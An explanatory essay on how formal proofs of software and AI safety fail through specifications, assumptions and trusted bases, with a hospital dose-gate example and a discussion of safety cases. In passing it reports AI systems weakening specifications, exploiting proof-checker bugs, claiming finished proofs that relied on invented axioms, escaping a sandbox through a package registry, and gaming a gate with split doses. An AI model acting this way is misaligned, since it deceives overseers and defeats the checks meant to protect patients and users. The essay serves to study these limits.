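The test program reads only once, when all the data remain, so the mistake has no effect and the proof succeeds. But suppose another program opens a block of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain for the second read, so the library reads 16 bytes beyond the end of the block. An attacker might be able to use such an error to read secret data from memory.

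By the time Lim and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Theorem had released proofs for 32 libraries. Lim and colleagues studied 29 of these, in which the original test programs used on average only 22% of each library's functions. They had AI agents write new test programs that use 89% and can call the functions in any permitted order. These programs revealed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved that the new programs never crash. This is harder because a proof has to cover sequences of calls of any length, which requires an invariant such as "the reading position never passes the end of the block".

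Even a proof about every permitted use would cover only crashes and similar errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, it rarely causes the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop might let a customer order minus one television and receive a refund. The program would not crash, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the problem.

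### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs that take little work let developers verify code that nobody would have spent years proving correct, and they make it easier to use code written by AI. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it, but someone still has to choose what to prove.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs about software that unpacks compressed files, while people decided on the specifications and the formal models. The agents worked through 1,595 sessions on one component. The work also exposed a bug that occurs when the input is empty.

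Developers could ask an AI to write the specification too, but Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give several reasons for caution. One is an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who asked an AI to translate the false claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language (the correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met. This makes the translated claim vacuously true, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

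In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. A second AI can catch some faulty specifications, but in a third study AI reviewers missed a quarter of them. An AI rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken a specification until it is easy to prove.

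*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification describes the right system. Making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with verification. It also helps people with bad intentions, who could make a computer virus more effective by proving that it never crashes.

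### Advice, persuasion and strategy

Amit and colleagues' method requires a definition of the correct answer to each question. Such definitions exist for mathematics and much of programming, but not for "Should I take this job?" A checker could usefully confirm that the AI added up the salary correctly and quoted the contract accurately, but not that the advice was good or that the AI hadn't selected facts to steer the person towards one decision.

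The specification could instead require that the advice lead to a good outcome. The proof would then need a definition of a good outcome and a world model that covers the person, the employer and the economy. Or the checker could accept any advice that the person rates highly. That is easy to check, but an AI could pass by telling people what they want to hear.

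## How have systems with proofs failed?

When verified systems have failed, it has nearly always been because an assumption behind the proof was false. Researchers who tested the parts that the proofs covered, sometimes for months, found almost no bugs. But most of this evidence comes from accidents and well-meaning testers, whereas an AI system might look for gaps to exploit.

### The trusted base

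The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof relies on without proving it. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, John Rushby introduced the idea in 1981 for computer security. In his version, the whole system is secure if a small part of it behaves as expected. The survey lists formal models (such as a model of the processor), components that nobody has modelled (such as the operating system) and the tools that check the proof as parts of a verified program's base. The specification belongs there too. For the gas valve, the base includes the 8-bar rule, the sensor, the motor that moves the valve and the chip that runs the program.

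### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers and keeps working if one crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while duplicating and reordering messages and making disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

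They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the thin layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, for example, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. It also crashed if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it used.

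Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did this anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests were bank transfers, that program could pay someone twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. In Chapar, a test was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever a post about it did, but it checked for the post instead, so it could never fail.

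The last three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst was in a program that read the verifier's reports. It stopped reading after the first message and missed a second one about the prover crashing. Whenever this happened, it approved any code, even code that asserted a contradiction.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent over eight months looking for errors in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found none. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 such errors in a single year. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. But verification is a good explanation for the difference, because a verified component can violate its intended specification only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the written specification or the tools, happens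 to hide it.

### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 C compilers. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

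One of the 11, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) states the theorem that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, then the compiled version behaves like the original. CompCert sometimes crashed, which did not violate the theorem because the theorem covers only successful compilations.

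Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its unverified front end. One of them made a program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too big, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. The researchers found no bugs in the verified middle part after six years of processor time, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs there.

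CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the code that had failed. The compiler is now part of a safety system for nuclear plants, and the system's engineers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof (*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, 2026).

A test of software that AI agents had written and verified gave a similar result. The agents had proved that their version of the compression library zlib recovers the original data exactly for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that a Claude agent ran the code about 105 million times without being told that it was verified. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs in order to run, and a crash in a part of the library that had no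 proofs.

### Two proofs with a gap between them

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, a procedure called a handshake gives it a fresh secret key. The device then encrypts data with this key and a counter. The counter must never repeat under the same key, or an eavesdropper may be able to recover some of the data.

Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. For over a decade, nobody found an attack other than guessing the password. Then Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counter.

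Both theorems were correct. The attacker never learned the key, and the encryption was secure as long as the counter didn't repeat. But the proofs didn't model when a device installs its key, and Vanhoef stressed that nobody had proved the combination secure. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a commentary on the flaw, observes that definitions matter a great deal in formal analysis.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later modelled the handshake and the encryption together, in enough detail to detect the attack. This was difficult because the Wi-Fi standard is more than three thousand pages long and its mechanisms interact, which makes them hard to analyse separately.

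### What seL4 assumes about hardware

The seL4 kernel has a proof that its code follows its specification and a proof of confidentiality, which shows that secrets don't leak from one program to another. The confidentiality proof assumes that the formal model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can travel. seL4's list of assumptions includes this one with the comment "We know this not to be the case."

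The missing channels involve timing. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one program reads from memory, it may push another program's data out of the cache. The second program can then measure that its data takes longer to read, and use the delay to infer which part of memory the first program used. The kernel's memory protection still works, since neither program reads the other's memory.

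The leak doesn't affect the proofs that the kernel follows its specification and that programs can't alter data without permission, because they don't rely on the assumption. Researchers are trying to prove that the kernel also prevents timing leaks, but that work was still under way in June 2026, when *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) described the remaining obstacles. In the meantime, people who need secrecy can read the list and take other precautions, such as running the two programs on separate machines, whereas Wi-Fi users had no such warning.

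### Cryptography and hard problems

A security proof in cryptography usually shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve some mathematical problem. If the problem is too hard to solve in practice, the system is secure. But nobody has proved that the problems used in practical cryptography are hard. Cryptographers assume they are because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. If somebody finds a fast method, the proof remains correct but no longer shows that the system is secure.

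In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The result didn't affect any system in use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics" and had always existed. They also said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell which security proofs, if any, rely on assumptions that the findings undermine.

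### Where the faults were

Three of these investigations searched a verified system for bugs, and their findings can be counted together. In the table, "assumptions" means what the developers took for granted about networks, disks, inputs, memory and processors. The last row covers the rest of the trusted base and any code that had no proof.

| Location of the fault | Distributed systems | CompCert | AI-written zlib | Total |
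|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Assumptions | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Tools and unverified code | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |

The table leaves out CompCert's crashes, which its theorem allows. The Wi-Fi flaw would add one to the specification row, because nobody had stated and proved the property users needed. seL4's timing leaks belong under assumptions.

The zero in the first row is good evidence, because the testers searched the verified code itself. The other rows are a less reliable guide to where faults usually are, because Fonseca and colleagues didn't look for bugs in, for example, the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware.

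Errors in specifications may also be undercounted, since a tester needs some independent standard to recognise one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One routine, for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits of a message into each number. This is right only for the smallest version of the scheme, but every proof succeeded. The developers found the mistake only when they compared the outputs for the larger versions with published answers.

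### Systems that search for gaps

As with testing, the rarity of a failure is little protection against an adversary. The memory error in Lean's supporting software, for instance, required a file with an absurdly large stated length, which an attacker can easily create. The number of remaining gaps therefore matters less against an adversary than whether the adversary can find and reach one.

AI systems can already find gaps in proof checkers. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but it was accepted by both the proof checker Lean and nanoda, a separately written program used to double-check Lean's results. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean failed to inspect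 part of the proof, and an older version of nanoda wrongly accepted that same part. Two checkers are normally much safer than one because their bugs are unlikely to coincide by chance, but they offer less protection against a system that can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases. Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (a kernel is the core of a proof checker).

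An AI can also add an assumption without telling anyone. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system whose early version had instructions not to cheat. That version reported finishing 97.1% of a library, but an audit found that 11 of its "proofs" relied on axioms it had made up. The system's designers then replaced the instructions with automatic checks wherever they could.

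Defenders can use the same abilities. Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026, release notes). The developers had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after receiving the report. Compilers and proof checkers should become more reliable as AI systems test them, provided that people who want to fix the bugs find them first.

The record is most relevant to ordinary software that an AI writes and proves correct, because such software has the same kinds of specification and trusted base as the systems in these studies. It is less reassuring about an AI agent that acts in the open world, where the assumptions are much harder to check. Chapar's developers relied on a false assumption about UDP even though they could have learned from any description of it that it loses messages.

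## How should a claim that a design guarantees one property be judged?

A claim that a design guarantees one property should be restated as a conditional, then judged by its specification, its assumptions and the harms it doesn't cover. A narrow guarantee can pass this examination and be well worth having. But the evidence for its assumptions usually limits how much safety it provides, however strong the proof is.

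The steps go in this order:

1. Restate the claim in the form "if these assumptions hold, this system has this property".
2. Find the specification and compare it with the wording of the announcement.
3. List the assumptions, including any that the proof uses without naming them.
4. Ask whether people can check each assumption without already knowing that the system is safe.
5. Test whether the guarantee is vacuous.
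6. List the harms it leaves open.
7. Ask whether the danger can move into those harms.
8. Ask what observation would show that the claim is false.

Agarwal wants anyone who publishes a safety claim to state whether they gave up soundness, completeness or speed, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what falls outside it. Few developers do this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure but notes that OpenAI measured it on an internal set of test prompts, so it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on other prompts.

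### From the announcement to the theorem

Suppose a company announces that its AI assistant for hospitals is "mathematically guaranteed never to cause an overdose". The assistant reads patients' records and sends orders to infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein. A small program called the gate sits between the assistant and the pumps. For each order, the gate looks up the patient's weight, checks the dose against a table of maximum doses, and blocks the order if the dose is too high. The company has published a machine-checked proof about the gate.

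Written as a conditional, the theorem is:

The probability that any single order delivers more than the table's maximum is at most one in a million per year if the recorded weight and the table are both right, the pump delivers the dose in the order, and every order passes through the gate.

The one in a million allows for random hardware faults that could corrupt the gate's memory.

The specification covers single orders and doesn't contain the word "overdose". A doctor would also call it an overdose if the assistant gave two full doses ten minutes apart, or gave a normal dose to someone whose kidneys can't clear the drug.

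The theorem names four assumptions. A careful reader will find at least one more, which is that the record and the table both give weights in kilograms. The hospital can check the four named ones as follows:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The recorded weight is right | Weigh a sample of patients |
| The table is right | Have pharmacists compare it with published limits |
| The pump delivers the dose in the order | Measure what comes out |
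| Every order passes through the gate | Inspect the network and try to reach a pump by another route |

The hospital can carry out these checks without knowing whether the assistant is safe. If the theorem assumed that the assistant never tries to get around the gate, the hospital could confirm that only by knowing how the assistant behaves in every situation, which the gate was meant to make unnecessary. Some published guarantees come close to this circularity. Nayebi's theorem about corrigible agents, for instance, assumes that the agent has learned to score honesty and deference accurately in every possible situation. The network inspection is also less reassuring if the assistant is good at finding routes that inspectors miss, as OpenAI's agents were when they escaped through a package registry.

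One can test a guarantee for vacuity by finding a system that obviously ought to fail and checking whether it passes. The gate does well on this test, since it blocks an order for ten times the maximum dose, and one in a million is far below 100%. But an assistant that never orders any drugs would also satisfy the theorem, so the hospital should ask separately how many patients get the right dose on time.

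The guarantee does not rule out doses that are too small, the wrong drug, the wrong patient, dangerous combinations of drugs, or repeated doses. The gate may make some of these more likely. If the developers rewarded the assistant for relieving pain quickly, it may learn that the gate blocks one large order but allows two smaller ones. The patient then gets the same overdose in two doses, even though the theorem still holds. Other errors can also go unnoticed if nurses who have read the word "guaranteed" stop checking the assistant's orders. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, add that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it. In that case, the danger remains in whatever people use instead.

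The company should say in advance which observations would count against its claim. If a pump log showed even one dose above the maximum, an assumption would almost certainly be false. If two permitted orders together poisoned a patient, the theorem would still hold, but the announcement would be wrong. If the company responds to every accident by pointing to another failed assumption, it may be right each time, but the hospital should become less confident in the remaining assumptions.

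### The chance that the argument is wrong

The company's figure of one in a million applies only if its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the harm, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound plus the risk if it isn't, each weighted by the probability of that case. A proof of safety puts an upper limit only on the risk if the argument is sound.

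Suppose the hospital is 95% confident that all the assumptions will hold this year. In the worst case, harm is certain if they don't, so the total is at most

0.000001 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05.

The upper limit is about 5%, which is 50,000 times the company's figure. The real risk is probably much lower, because a wrong weight in one record needn't lead to an excessive dose. If an assumption's failure leads to harm in one case out of ten, the total is about 0.5%, and nearly all of it still comes from failed assumptions. Improving the proof's figure to one in a billion would therefore make almost no difference. But if better evidence raised the hospital's confidence in the assumptions from 95% to 99%, the upper limit would fall from 5% to 1%.

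Ord and colleagues were writing about possible catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the probability rises to just over one in a million. They consider one in a thousand an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

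They also split A into three parts. The theory behind the argument has to be adequate, the model has to be adequate, and the calculations have to be correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations).

A machine-checked proof mainly improves the last factor. This is useful because about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, largely through rounding and copying errors. But some errors arise between programs. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used Imperial units and another expected metric ones. A proof checker might not have prevented the loss, since each program could have been proved correct on its own. The hospital's weight records and the gate's table could have the same mismatch.

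When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because almost any plausible figure for the case where the argument fails will be higher. For a moderate risk, doubt could just as well lower the estimate. Any argument might have a flaw, but Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument reduces the problem. The hospital, for example, could load each pump with a syringe that holds only one safe dose for that patient. If the gate's assumptions and the syringe's each have a 5% chance of failing, independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

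### When guarantees combine

Two guarantees about the same system combine if their assumptions are compatible. If A₁ implies P₁ and A₂ implies P₂, then A₁ and A₂ together imply both P₁ and P₂. Suppose the company also proves that patients' data never leave the hospital, on the assumption that the system has no outside connection. If the dose table is right only because the system downloads a new version every night, the two sets of assumptions can't both hold, and the combined theorem is valid but vacuous. Even when the assumptions are compatible, there are more of them to get wrong. If the hospital is 95% confident in each set, its confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%.

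Joining separate components is harder. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that for many properties, engineers can use Abadi and Lamport's principle to work out from the components' specifications whether the whole system meets its own. The principle works for properties that we can judge by looking at one run at a time, such as "the valve is never open above 8 bar". Some kinds of secrecy can't be judged this way. A machine that shows the public a random digit every second reveals nothing about any secret. If it instead shows the last secret digit that somebody typed in, it leaks the secret. Yet every run of the new machine was also a possible run of the old one, so no single run breaks a rule that the old machine kept. The leak arises because the other possible runs have disappeared.

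One such property is noninterference, which roughly means that what users with secret access do has no effect on what the public can see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that components with this property can lose it when somebody joins them. A small example shows how this can happen:

- **Component A** holds a secret digit. It picks a random digit, sends it out on a private line, and receives a digit on another private line. It then adds the secret to its random digit, subtracts the digit it received, and publishes the last digit of the result (counting round from 9 to 0 as on a dial). If the secret is 7, the random digit 5 and the received digit 2, it publishes 0.
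- **Component B** sends back every digit it receives on its private line, and publishes nothing.

On its own, A reveals nothing, because any secret could have produced the published digit if the random digit had been different. B reveals nothing on its own either. But if an engineer connects the private lines of A and B, B sends the 5 back to A, and A publishes 7 + 5 − 5 = 7, which is the secret.

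A's secret stays hidden only if the digit A receives doesn't depend on its own random digit, and the feedback loop through B breaks that condition. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference still holds when engineers join components without feedback, and described a way to preserve it with feedback. Some related properties still hold however the components are joined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proved this for restrictiveness, and McLean proved it for a simpler property, separability. Designers who expect others to build on their component can therefore choose to prove a property that will still hold after joining.

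Feedback is normal in AI systems, since agents exchange messages, use tools and react to the results. A secrecy proof for one agent may therefore not hold once it is part of a team. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) plans to design mechanisms with useful guarantees, find out whether those guarantees still hold in larger systems of models, tools, people and institutions, and look for impossibility results. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the paper on self-proving models, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, together with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team.

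RESI takes cryptography as its model because precise definitions of security replaced a long cycle of breaking codes and patching them. The comparison is encouraging for the parts of the problem that mathematicians can define, but less so for people and institutions, because mathematicians have to assume how they will behave. The institute is still planning this work and has not yet announced the topics of its working groups.

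### Safeguards that fail together

Developers who doubt that any one safeguard is enough often use several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls the company's approach "defense in depth". The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. The extra layers help less if they fail in the same situations.

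Suppose the hospital has the gate, a second AI that reviews orders, and an alarm on each pump, and each misses 1% of dangerous orders. All three miss the same dangerous order one time in a million if they fail independently, and one time in a hundred if they always fail together. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, but even a rare shared cause can raise it greatly. If all three read the patient's weight from the same record, and one dangerous order in a thousand gets through because that record is wrong, they fail together at least a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent.

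Dung and Mai, who first posted their study in 2025, looked for shared causes among seven techniques for aligning AI. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which techniques were prone to each:

| Technique | Prone to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings of answers | 5 | 0 |
| Training on another AI's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers | 6 | 0 |
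| Debate between two AIs before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Adjusting the model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Having a person split tasks among weaker AIs, then training a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques require few extra resources and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five failure conditions. They could fail if AI abilities grow very far or very suddenly, if models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. They could also fail if training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave more widely, or if a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere. Even if all three are used together, any of these conditions could still make them fail. Debate and adjusting internal representations complement each other much better, since the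 last condition is the only one they clearly share. Scientist AI is the only technique that avoids that condition, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it.

These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and didn't measure how often any techniques fail together. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists the task-splitting technique as not prone to deception or collusion between AIs, while the text says it may be prone to both. The study still gives a good reason to ask what a new safeguard has in common with the old ones before counting it as an extra layer. A proof about a gate can add a lot, because the gate blocks an excessive dose whether or not the assistant is honest, while three proofs that rely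 on the same world model add much less.

### Safety cases

To judge the whole system, a hospital has to combine the proof with test results, inspections and evidence about its staff. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

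*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, adapts the method to advanced AI. Developers first describe the system and its setting, then replace the vague claim that it won't cause a catastrophe with specific ones, such as that nobody will copy the model off the company's servers. They justify their assumptions about the setting and argue that each unacceptable outcome won't occur. They may argue that the AI lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it can be trusted. In such a case, a proof supports one claim, and each of its assumptions becomes another claim that needs evidence.

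When every part of a long argument must be right, each part needs very strong support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be right. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, and independent errors, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% where the evidence depends on predicting the future. They note that confidence might be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim.

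The UK government's AI Security Institute began a programme on safety cases in 2024. It judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because too many scientific questions were open. It therefore set out to publish sketches, which describe the arguments and evidence a full case would need, and to have people look for flaws in them. Its researchers have since produced sketches about cyberattacks and controlling an AI that may be untrustworthy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

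Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, think AI safety cases use too little of the method they are named after. In aviation, engineers develop a safety case alongside the aircraft, from the first design decisions until it goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. One template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't argue that the evidence is sufficient. A badly done safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. The AI researcher Greenblatt worries that writing safety cases is bad for people's judgement, and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout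 development.

OpenAI has since accepted part of this criticism in principle. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

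Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that frontier developers don't provide safety cases for their models, although companies that build products on those models would benefit from using them in their own safety cases. If the company behind the hospital assistant bought its model from such a developer, it can write a good safety case for the gate. But it has to rely on its own tests for the risk of a wrong drug or wrong patient, where safety depends on the model.

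### The verdict on the hospital assistant

The theorem is true and useful, but the announcement is false as worded because the assistant can cause an overdose with two permitted orders. An accurate announcement would read: "No single order will exceed the maximum in the dose table, except through a hardware fault with a probability of at most one in a million per year. This assumes that the table and the patient's recorded weight are correct, the pump works, and nothing bypasses the gate."

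On those terms, the hospital could reasonably buy the system, on some conditions. The company should extend the gate's rule to cover the total daily dose and make sure the assistant can't edit the weight records or the table. The hospital should reweigh patients before giving the most dangerous drugs, keep its nurses' checks for the wrong drug and the wrong patient, and report any excessive dose to the company. If the company refuses to change the rule about single orders, the syringes become much more important.

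A manager who thinks the guarantee covers safety in general might cancel the nurses' checks. Patients could then be worse off than before the hospital bought the gate, even if the gate never fails.

Rejecting the gate because it can't detect the wrong drug would also be a mistake. Studies that Ord and colleagues cite suggest that hospitals get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give a drug, and the gate would block some of those errors. Critics make a similar mistake if they dismiss the Scientist AI theorem merely because its scope statement excludes misuse and honest errors. A better reason to doubt the theorem is that nobody has measured the constants in its bound. By contrast, a pharmacist and a technician can check the gate's assumptions in a few days, so the hospital has little reason to do without its protection.
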